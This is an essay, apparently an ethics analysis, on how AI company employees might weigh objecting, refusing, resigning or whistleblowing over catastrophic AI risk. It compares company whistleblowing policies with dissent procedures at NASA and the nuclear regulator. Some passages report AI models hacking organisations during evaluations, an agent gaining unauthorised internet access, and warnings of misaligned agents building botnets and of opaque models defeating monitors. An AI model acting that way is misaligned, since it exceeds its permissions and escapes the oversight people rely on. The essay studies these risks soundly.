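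KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google as well, so the problem extends beyond one company. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. But Meta's and Google's cases also came from cybersecurity tests, so they are weak evidence of how models behave in routine work. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the possibility that the hacks reflect ordinary negligence across the industry. Even then, an employee could reasonably fear a project because she expects her company to be negligent again.

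### What the risk estimates are estimates of

In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave his estimate of the risk of extinction, according to The Irish Times. NDTV reports an estimate by Amodei. Two older studies drew on larger groups. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Karger and colleagues had AI experts debate with superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions (*Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023).

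| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 10–25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

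Hubinger's figure is more than 25 times the superforecasters', although it covers a much shorter period. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Their argument seems right, but it applies to the low numbers too. The superforecasters had also given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025.

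None of the estimates concerns a particular model. They support the belief that an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility, so a manager can't fairly treat the engineer as a crank for raising it. But the engineer can't use them to judge whether next month's training run adds to the risk or reduces it. Hubinger's reasons help her more than his number does. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes the fuller version of his post, in which he says that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is "not clearly on track to". She can look into that, and ask what the plan is for her own model and whether anyone has tested it. Hubinger wrote the post while working at Anthropic, in support of Jacob Coxon, who had just left, so two people with similar fears had made opposite choices about their jobs.

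Executives' statements are harder to weigh, because an executive can gain from sounding worried as well as from sounding calm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that risk prevention can keep up. Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Amodei later announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which lost it time against its rivals. Yet its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence about motives, but it makes it harder to assume that a public warning must hurt the company and therefore be sincere.

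An executive's claim is more useful when events could prove it wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An engineer can ask whether her model could do this and what would stop it.

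Developers also publish a system card with most major models, describing how they tested the model and what they found. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low. The company said the model was the best aligned it had trained but probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had released, because people would trust a more capable model with harder and more dangerous work. Although the company that sells the model writes the card, a card like this is good evidence against the claim that the released model, with its safeguards, is about to cause a catastrophe. It is weak evidence about a successor with a different design, or about an internal model that runs without those safeguards, as the main one in the Hugging Face attack did.

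### When informed people disagree

Suppose the engineer has done all this and still thinks the chance is 10%, while a colleague who has read the same test results thinks it is 0.1%. Philosophers dispute how far she should change her mind. David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, so each should become much less sure. Christensen and Adam Elga think that a person should give an equally reliable peer's judgment about as much weight as her own. Thomas Kelly replies that the evidence itself still counts, so if one friend added correctly and the other slipped, the first has better grounds for her answer.

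Even if the engineer wants to meet her colleague halfway, two reasonable ways of doing so give answers that differ by a factor of five. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%. The geometric mean is 1%, which is a tenth of the higher estimate and ten times the lower one.

Disagreements in AI safety are also often about more than arithmetic. Amodei thinks that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China allows, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. More test results might not settle this disagreement. The experts and superforecasters in Karger's study barely converged after months of argument.

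Opinion inside the companies is similarly divided. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarises Mills's report, some insiders believe the problem can be fixed while others want training halted. Mint reports that researchers disagree with executives about whether to continue. These accounts contradict both a worried employee's claim that everyone who has seen the models agrees with her and her managers' claim that only outsiders are afraid.

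Some people who disagree are not peers, though, because they have seen more evidence. For example, METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmark tests at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster.

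An engineer who has read such material may reasonably hold a belief that an outside professor can't assess. But the material may be less conclusive than she thinks. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers were as unsure as Anthropic's about how to put it together. She may also know only part of the company's work. If another team has already tested monitors on looped models, she needs to find that out before she relies on her confidential knowledge.

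### Pressure in both directions

People at an AI company are not a random sample of those who understand AI. Thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. A company that attracts people who already worry about AI will have many worried employees however dangerous its models are. When the most worried resign, the remaining staff are less worried on average, even though the models have not changed.

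Employees who own shares in an AI company have a financial reason to hope that its models are safe. Anthropic, for example, was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading and later around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. People also had a reputational reason to play down the danger, at least until recently. In a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, said that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist, and that after Coxon's resignation there was "a bit of a dam break".

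When many people speak up at once, their agreement is hard to interpret. Ten colleagues who voice the same fear in a week may each have held it privately for years for their own reasons, or nine may have picked it up from the tenth in a group chat. The engineer can protect her own judgment by writing down her estimate and reasons before she reads anyone else's, and she can ask colleagues what they had concluded before the latest resignation. She should also ask herself whether she would interpret the test results differently if she had no shares in the company, or if her friends at work were less frightened.

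Outsiders also apply these discounts to what she says. Olson (2026) observes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it. This distrust gives her a practical reason to make a claim that others can check, but it isn't evidence that she is wrong.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each employee judges carefully, a harmful mistake becomes more likely when many of them can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg give an example in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). A group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, and any of them could publish the discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, but if publishing would be a mistake, only one of them has to misjudge it for publication to happen, so the scientist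 most optimistic about publishing effectively decides for the group.

Suppose that *n* people each have a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, and that their errors are independent. The chance that one person gets it right is 1 − *p*, the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one acts wrongly is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each employee independently has a 0.1% chance of misjudging whether a project is dangerous, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is about 10% with 100 employees and about 63% with 1,000.

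The unilateralist's curse applies to acts that one person can complete, such as publishing a model's weights or wrecking a training run. It barely applies to an engineer who declines a task that a colleague will then do. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that people who can complete such an act alone should be less ready to do so than their own judgment suggests. They can discuss it with the others first, or give weight to the fact that others who could have acted did not. But at an AI company, those others may have held back because they own shares in it, or because they never saw the evidence.

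One reply is that employees' errors are not independent. If all 1,000 rely on the same evaluation, and it has a 0.1% chance of misleading every one of them, then the chance that anyone wrongly acts is 0.1%, not the 63% it would be if their errors were independent. Real companies presumably fall somewhere between. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they don't help the engineer much, because her colleagues' agreement is weaker evidence that she is right if the same faulty evaluation would mislead them all.

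The other reply is that the company is acting unilaterally too. If it trains a dangerous model while other developers and much of the public think it shouldn't, everyone bears the risk that it is wrong. Suppose five companies could each train such a model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. By the same formula, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. So the curse gives no reason to presume that the employer is right, and a company that cites it against a leaker should explain why it doesn't apply to its own decision to train. But the company's unilateral decision doesn't by itself justify the engineer in making another. If any employee could stop any project, the most pessimistic employee would determine which projects continued, and good projects would stop along with bad ones.

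### What one act would change

The stakes in AI can make almost any act look worthwhile. As an illustration, an act that cut the risk of killing all eight billion people by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, more than almost anyone saves in a career. Now suppose that the act might backfire. Let *a* be the chance that it lowers the risk, *b* the chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, *d* the size of that change and *N* the number of people at risk. Then the expected number of lives saved is

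(*a* − *b*) × *d* × *N*.

If the act is certain to help, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the result is 8,000. If it is as likely to backfire as to help, the result is zero, however many people are at risk. With a 30% chance of helping and a 20% chance of backfiring, the result is 800.

The formula does not include the total risk of catastrophe. If Hubinger is right that this risk exceeds 10%, the expected death toll is more than 800 million, but an act that doesn't change the risk saves none of those people. The total limits what an act could achieve, since no act can cut a one-in-ten-million risk by one in a million. But two employees who disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50% may still agree on whether a given act would help.

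An employee's defiance could make things worse. If a careful engineer leaves, a careless one may take over the work. A leaked design may show rivals how to build the same opaque model, and McCandlish gave a similar reason for Anthropic's redactions. Nobody can measure an effect of one in a million, so if her case depends on a tiny difference between *a* and *b*, she is guessing whether her act does any good.

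She can estimate more immediate effects better. By her own invented figures, switching to a readable design would cut the chance of a fatal loss of control from 10% to 4%. If a well-documented warning has a 5% chance of persuading her managers to switch, it lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, or 3,000 in a million.

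## Objecting inside the company first

In the invented figures for the engineer's case, a well-documented warning has a 5% chance of persuading her managers to switch designs. It would take her a few days and burden the company very little, so she should normally try it before anything that breaches a duty. Most philosophers who defend principled defiance require a step like this. Rawls wants ordinary appeals to have failed before citizens break the law, and the business ethicist Richard De George expects employees to exhaust a firm's own procedures before they go public. Sissela Bok, in "Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility" (1980), treats public accusation as a last resort because even a correct accusation does so much damage.

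An engineer who objects internally can test her belief, since managers may have evidence she hasn't seen. She also gives the company a chance to correct itself, as a written objection might have done before OpenAI resumed the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. She can still take stronger action later, whereas she can't take back a leak.

The requirement to object internally first matters most for disclosing secrets and for obstruction. An engineer who tells her manager that she won't do a task is already objecting internally, so she only needs to give her reasons as well, early enough for the company to respond.

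### When she may skip the step

Bok lets an employee bypass the usual channels if there is no time for them, or if the institution would use her warning to silence her. OpenAI (2026) lists similar grounds in the European appendix to its Raising Concerns Policy. According to the appendix, EU law may protect someone who goes straight to the press if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that if she reported to an authority, she would suffer retaliation or someone would conceal the evidence.

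These exceptions are narrower than they look. Even when harm is imminent, the engineer usually has time to object internally, because a call to someone who can halt a training run takes five minutes. If her manager has hidden a failed test, she has good reason to go to his superiors, but not yet to a newspaper. She has a stronger case for going outside the company if the chief executive and the board have both seen her evidence and decided to go ahead, since another memo would give them no new information.

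Fear of retaliation is harder to judge. An anonymous report may protect her, but if only five people know the design, her managers can guess who wrote it. If they dismiss her, she also loses the access she needs to see whether the danger is growing. She has a strong case for not objecting internally first if her employer has punished people for similar warnings. A general sense that companies dislike critics is not enough, because it would excuse every employee from objecting internally.

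### What to put in the objection

A manager can do more with a memo that identifies the disputed instruction, the expected harm, the evidence, a remedy and a date for an answer than with a complaint that the project is dangerous. Suppose the company wants the engineer to start tuning the looped model on 2 November. She could give her estimates for the looped design and a readable one, explain her reasons, mark which figures are guesses, and include the best evidence against her view. As a remedy, she could ask the company to run the planted-habit test on a small looped model, and she could request a decision by 26 October.

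The test commits her as well as the company, since she would have to accept a result that favoured the monitors. She could ask for a transfer instead, which would spare her conscience but leave the public at the same risk. Her deadline for a reply should give the company time to answer seriously while the answer can still change something. Without a deadline, the company can refuse her by not replying until the run has finished.

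She should also be careful about where she keeps the memo. OpenAI's policy treats taking its documents outside the company's systems as theft unless the law protects it. It is safer to keep a dated note at home saying that she objected, with nothing about the design.

### What AI companies offer

OpenAI's policy lets staff raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm", a much lower bar than "likely" harm. OpenAI prefers employees to start with ordinary discussion, but they can go at any time to its Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports. Compliance reviews the concern with experts and may pass it to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the AI whistleblower campaign group AIWI, calls the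 policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

But Compliance only checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. If well-informed executives chose the looped design, the engineer may learn only that they did. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns. California's SB 53 does require monthly updates on some reports of catastrophic risk. OpenAI also forbids retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in *misconduct*, but this would not cover an engineer who refuses to train a model that the law and company policy allow.

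Anthropic's published channel has a different gap, in that it covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy but not the objection that the policy itself is too weak. The policy sets out how Anthropic will manage catastrophic risks, and *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2024 post by the company, announced that employees can report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to AIWI, this is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. In its log of changes to the scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) records an early 2026 revision of the reporting rules that added channels and a way to ask informally whether something is a breach. The engineer could still have no breach to report if the scaling policy permits her model.

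In its Code of Conduct, Google directs employees with concerns to a manager, human resources, its ethics office or a helpline. Those who suspect misconduct by the chief executive or other top executives can also write, anonymously if they like, to the audit committee of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet warns on the helpline's page that it can't contact anonymous reporters, so they must check back themselves. These public instructions mainly concern breaches of the Code, company policy or the law. Google DeepMind reported having internal policies that go much further in its answers to *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies. It said these policies cover fears of losing control of a model even when nobody has broken a rule, and promise an outcome within 90 days. Outsiders can't check this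 because the policies aren't public.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points, each from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and xAI 1.0. The top three are too close to rank, and their scores on individual points matter more to an employee. Anthropic scored 0 on providing a separate route for reporting senior executives. OpenAI scored 10 on acknowledging reports promptly, although the deadline in its policy applies only to reports of misconduct.

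Board members and outside evaluators, who don't run the project, could hear her objection. OpenAI told the institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but under the published procedure for safety concerns, Compliance decides whether to pass a concern on to the board's safety committee. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to appoint some of its directors, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trustees hold that power, so an employee would have to persuade them to use it.

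Anthropic's staff can also talk to METR's evaluators, but not about model architectures, so if the engineer worked there, she could not raise her main concern with them. Outside testers may arrive too late. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal models before staff use them widely rather than afterwards.

None of this shows whether the channels work. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to publishing statistics on how staff use its channel and what follows. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave a zero for measuring effectiveness to all nine companies it graded. AIWI, which is campaigning for better policies, claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know or understand the ones their companies have. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their policies, cites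 US Securities and Exchange Commission data showing that three-quarters of the people who won the Commission's whistleblower awards had first tried to fix the problem internally. This suggests that employees usually try but can't show how often they succeed, because people whose employers listened had less reason to go to the Commission.

A former Google DeepMind employee who opposed a classified Pentagon contract and then resigned reports in Transformer that the deal included no binding concessions to employees who had raised ethical concerns. This doesn't prove that the process was a sham, because an employer can hear an objection fairly and still reject it. But an employee who has had a full answer has met the requirement to object inside the company first, even if the answer was no.

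### The "Right to Warn" letter

Some of these policies answer demands that employees made two years earlier. On 4 June 2024, as TechRepublic reported, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking AI companies for whistleblower protection and "a culture of open criticism". Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* took it as a sign that people across the industry were afraid to raise serious safety concerns. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

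1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away a critic's vested pay or shares.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They would let current and former employees raise concerns publicly too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

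Companies have gone furthest in limiting non-disparagement clauses. Anthropic renounced them in severance agreements in July 2024, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it keeps them only where both sides have agreed not to disparage each other. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that some of its clauses could limit public disclosure but not reports to managers or regulators. Meta, by contrast, obtained an arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach.

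On the second, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept anonymous reports, but none has published a procedure for reaching all three recipients the letter named. The third depends largely on what companies do in practice. Hubinger published his estimate of the risk of extinction while working at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may make its staff more cautious.

No company has clearly adopted the fourth. In a statement published with its policy, OpenAI (2026) repeated that revealing trade secrets is forbidden unless the law protects the disclosure. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 0, OpenAI 5 and Google 10 for protecting disclosures to the media. A Google employee would still be unwise to rely on that score without reading the company's internal policies.

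### How other hazardous fields handle dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinions programme is a formal procedure for staff who think the agency has made a mistake. Under its 2015 directive, an employee first talks to her supervisor. If that fails, she submits a written statement of the agency's position, her own, and what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt hers. A senior manager appoints a panel of people who have not worked on the issue, including one from a list she proposes. The panel reports to the manager, who makes a decision. The employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. She can also ask the agency to publish the file at the end.

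In July 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, used the programme to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The agency rejected his view and, in September 2014, his appeal. People outside his chain of command had given him a reasoned answer, but the plant kept running during the 14 months this took. Not all staff trust the system, either. An internal study of reprisals in 2018 reported that some employees who had raised differing views believed their careers had suffered, and that others stayed silent because they feared the same would happen to them.

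NASA's process is faster. The agency strengthened it after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had asked for images of the damaged wing, and managers had not obtained them. Under NASA's project rules, someone who disagrees with a decision may support it anyway or file a formal dissent. After a dissent, the two sides jointly write down which facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends, and take the document to the next level of management. A dissent can go all the way to the NASA Administrator, and in an emergency the parties can present it orally and write it up later. Engineering and safety staff also have a chain of command separate from the project's.

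In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might break off its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections but overruled them. The crew returned safely, though one safe flight doesn't prove the two men wrong. Trust has been weaker more recently. In July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees signed a public dissent called the Voyager Declaration, many of them anonymously. They complained that a culture of silence had taken hold.

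At the nuclear regulator and usually at NASA, the employer's decision stands unless the dissenter wins. Stop-work authority reverses this default. US rules for offshore oil and gas require operators to let anyone on a facility halt work, or decline a task, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Others must stop at once. Work resumes only when a designated person on the facility decides that the danger has passed or never existed, and that person must record the decision in writing.

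Workers still have to feel safe using a stop-work policy. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, had such a policy when the rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. In a survey of the crew the month before, later reported by The New York Times, only about half of those interviewed felt they could report risky actions without reprisal.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns does not give employees stop-work authority, and the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Yet this authority would have suited OpenAI's security tests in May, because anyone who noticed the agent's unauthorised internet access could have paused the tests for an hour while a designated person looked at the logs. Mistaken stops would be common if 1,000 employees had this power, but they would be short, because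 the employee who started a pause could not prolong it.

Stop-work authority is a poor fit for the looped model, because the model's danger is disputed and months away, and nobody could settle the dispute in an hour. A panel like the nuclear regulator's, with one member chosen from the engineer's own list, would suit her objection better, but it would have to report before 2 November.

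## Refusing, resigning or working less: the moral arguments

Suppose the engineer's managers answer her memo by 26 October. They have read it carefully, trust their access controls to contain the looped model, and want her to start tuning it on 2 November without the planted-habit test. She has objected inside the company and lost, and now has to decide whether to do the work. People who defend refusal usually appeal to her integrity, to her complicity in whatever harm follows, or to a professional's duty to the public.

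### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). His example is George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist points out that the research will continue regardless. If George declines, the post will certainly go to someone without scruples who will push the research faster.

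A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would have to tell George to take the job, because his family would benefit and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. He argued that people build their lives around certain commitments, and that a theory requiring George to drop his whenever someone else's plans change which act has the best consequences cuts him off from his own actions. Williams also thought that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, so if the other man speeds up the research, that is his doing and not George's.

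This gives the engineer a reason to refuse even if a colleague will do her part. But the reason is more about her own life than about the model. A researcher devoted to building AI as fast as possible could cite his integrity, in the same sense, to refuse to add safety checks. Williams also didn't think that integrity should always prevail. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and a traveller called Jim can save nineteen by shooting one himself. Williams supposed that Jim probably should. If staying on the project made a disaster less likely, the engineer would be closer to Jim than to George, and refusing in order to avoid personal involvement would look self-indulgent.

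### Would someone else do it?

George knows what will happen if he declines only because Williams stipulates it, and nobody at an AI company has that certainty. Let *q* be the chance that someone else takes over the engineer's work. Let *R*₁ be the risk of disaster if she does the work, *R*₂ the risk if a successor does it, and *R*₃ the risk if nobody does and the company has to change its plans. Her refusal then changes the risk by

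*q* × (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + (1 − *q*) × (*R*₃ − *R*₁).

On her own invented figures, *R*₁ is 10%, and it would be 4% with a readable design. Suppose a less careful successor would raise the risk to 11%, and the company would switch to the readable design if it had no successor. If a successor is 90% likely, her refusal raises the risk by 0.3 percentage points. If a successor is 80% likely, her refusal lowers it by 0.4 points. The break-even point is about 86%, so she needs to know who else can tune this particular model. A general belief that everyone is replaceable, or that AI researchers are scarce, isn't precise enough.

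Calls for AI staff to quit often meet the argument that they would simply be replaced. One commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an undated forum post that begs them to resign, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50% but still advised against quitting. He wrote that whoever takes the job will probably be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger. That may be true of the average recruit, but a company that attracts worried people will often replace one with another. The replacement may also come from a rival, which then has a vacancy to fill.

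Some employees are harder to replace than others, so their resignations may carry more weight. Alexander Turner, a research scientist who opposed his employer's contract with the Pentagon, considered this before he resigned. Turner (2026) writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he judged Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but that losing ten people who were hard to replace might change its mind.

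### Complicity

Some philosophers deny that being replaceable excuses anyone. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and hardly any of them individually changed the number of dead. Kutz holds each of them accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally took part. On his view, the fact that a colleague would have tuned the model anyway doesn't excuse the engineer.

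In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They ask how bad the main wrong is, how much a person's act contributes to it, and how freely and knowingly she acts. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose counts separately against her. The engineer would share little of that purpose, since she would rather the company built something else. But she understands the danger better than almost anyone, and tuning the model contributes far more directly to the harm than cooking lunch for the people who tune it does.

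Someone is complicit only if they contribute to a wrong, though. If her managers are right that the access controls will hold, neither they nor she is doing anything terrible, so all the doubts about her 10% figure are also doubts about whether she is complicit. Her evidence may still justify refusing, but she should be slower to call her colleagues accomplices.

Complicity can also easily be extended to more people. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon took his concerns to his bosses before he left Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role, but decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race." If that is right, everyone who works at the company is complicit, and perhaps so is anyone who pays for its chatbot. It helps to treat complicity as a matter of degree. Someone who builds better monitors may add a little to the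 race by making the company's products easier to sell, but she contributes much less to a loss of control than someone who makes the monitors useless. Lepora and Goodin also accept that a person may sometimes be right to do something that makes her complicit. One of their cases is the doctors who treated refugees in camps partly controlled by people who had carried out the Rwandan genocide.

### What a professional owes the public

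Engineers have long had written rules about orders that endanger people. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to hold the public's safety, health and welfare paramount. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If the employer insists on plans that don't conform to applicable engineering standards, she must withdraw from the project. The code thus makes refusal a duty, whereas the argument from integrity holds only that others should respect a person's choice to refuse.

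The duty to withdraw applies only where standards exist, but no profession has settled how readable a model's reasoning must be. A structural engineer can point to the load tables that a bridge design ignores, while an AI engineer has only her own estimate and some test results. Many AI engineers also hold no engineering licence, so no licensing board can discipline them for going ahead.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, revised its own code in 2018, and Section 2.5 comes closer to her case. It calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. It says that a system whose future risks can't be reliably predicted needs frequent risk reassessment in use, "or it should not be deployed." This would support her if the company released the looped model and stopped checking it, but it doesn't clearly forbid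 training one.

Section 2.3 of the ACM code requires members to follow the law and their employer's policies unless there is a "compelling ethical justification" for doing otherwise. They should consider challenging a rule through existing channels before they break it, as the engineer did with her memo. Anyone who breaks a rule must consider the consequences and accept responsibility. Accepting responsibility presumably rules out hiding the act, but it doesn't oblige the engineer to accept whatever punishment follows. She can admit that she refused and still argue that dismissing her was unfair.

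The codes also show that a professional's duty to her employer has always had limits. A company that hires computing professionals can expect some of them to take their profession's rules seriously.

### "You took the job"

The most common objection to a refusal is that the employee chose a very well-paid job, knew what the company did and can leave whenever she likes. This is partly right, because an employee who thinks nobody should build advanced AI objects to the company's whole business and can't fairly stay on full pay while declining to contribute to it.

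The objecting employee refuses only to take part in a serious wrong, which her promise to follow ordinary directions doesn't cover. She may also have joined before the company's models stopped reasoning in readable notes. Leaving isn't always easy, since an engineer on an H-1B visa generally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the United States. A company that lets people object only by resigning will also lose the employees most likely to notice its mistakes.

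Her refusal also burdens her employer and colleagues. If she refuses on the morning of 2 November, someone has to cancel other plans and learn her part of the project in a hurry. She can reduce this burden by giving notice, handing over her work properly and taking on other tasks, perhaps dull ones. The remaining disruption is similar to that caused by an employee falling ill, unless she is very hard to replace.

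Conscience can also be wrong. Jonathan Bennett's "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) discusses the episode where Huck feels guilty for helping a runaway slave. His conscience tells him to turn the man in, but his sympathy is a better guide. The engineer can guard against a similar mistake by saying what result would change her mind, as she did when she proposed the planted-habit test. A mistaken refusal also does less damage than a mistaken leak, because others can carry on with the work.

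### Doctors who refuse

Medical ethicists have argued for decades about whether hospitals should accommodate a doctor's conscience. In "Conscientious Objection in Medicine", Julian Savulescu (2006) argued that people who won't provide legal and beneficial care because of their own values should not be doctors. Patients who are turned away have to find another doctor, which most disadvantages those who know least about the system. He imagined an intensive-care doctor who refuses to treat anyone over 70 because he believes they have already had a fair share of life. No hospital would tolerate that, and Savulescu saw no good reason to treat religious objections more leniently. He would allow exceptions where enough other doctors are willing to do the work.

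In *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (2011), Mark Wicclair defends accommodating doctors' conscientious objections within limits. Making a doctor act against her core moral beliefs damages her integrity, and he thinks this harm is serious enough that hospitals should try to avoid it. But the patient must still get information and timely care, the doctor should give advance notice, and she must not place excessive burdens on her colleagues. He would not accommodate an objection based on racial prejudice.

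The engineer meets Wicclair's conditions fairly easily, since she has given notice, colleagues can do her part, and no patient is waiting for the looped model. Savulescu's main complaint, that doctors put their own values ahead of the people they serve, also fits her badly, because she refuses work that she thinks endangers the public. His point about consistency does apply. If the company excuses her, it will have to decide whether to excuse an engineer who won't work on safety training because he regards it as censorship. It could excuse both, but if it judges which objection is better, it is no longer respecting conscience as such.

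Scarcity also affects the two professions differently. The only gynaecologist in a district has a weak claim to refuse, because her patients have nowhere else to go. When an AI researcher is the only person who can make a dangerous design work, her refusal harms the company most, but it also does most to protect the public if she is right. Her choice then decides whether the project happens, not just whether she takes part, so she needs better evidence than someone whose refusal changes only who does the work. An easily replaced engineer has a strong claim to be excused, but her refusal achieves little.

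### Resigning in public

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up the attempt, and he left Los Alamos around Christmas. People often describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience. The authorities let him go on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. His former colleagues tested a bomb the following July. His later influence came from decades of work outside the project, above all in the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

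David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned much more publicly. In 1985 he was earning $1,000 a day on a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas had worked for the military before and did not object to weapons research in general. He concluded that nobody could write trustworthy software for the shield, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before it had to work in a war. He resigned that June and published short essays explaining why. Other specialists could check his reasoning without seeing any secrets, and in 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also warned that the software might fail catastrophically in its first battle. The programme continued into the 1990s but never produced the shield Reagan had described.

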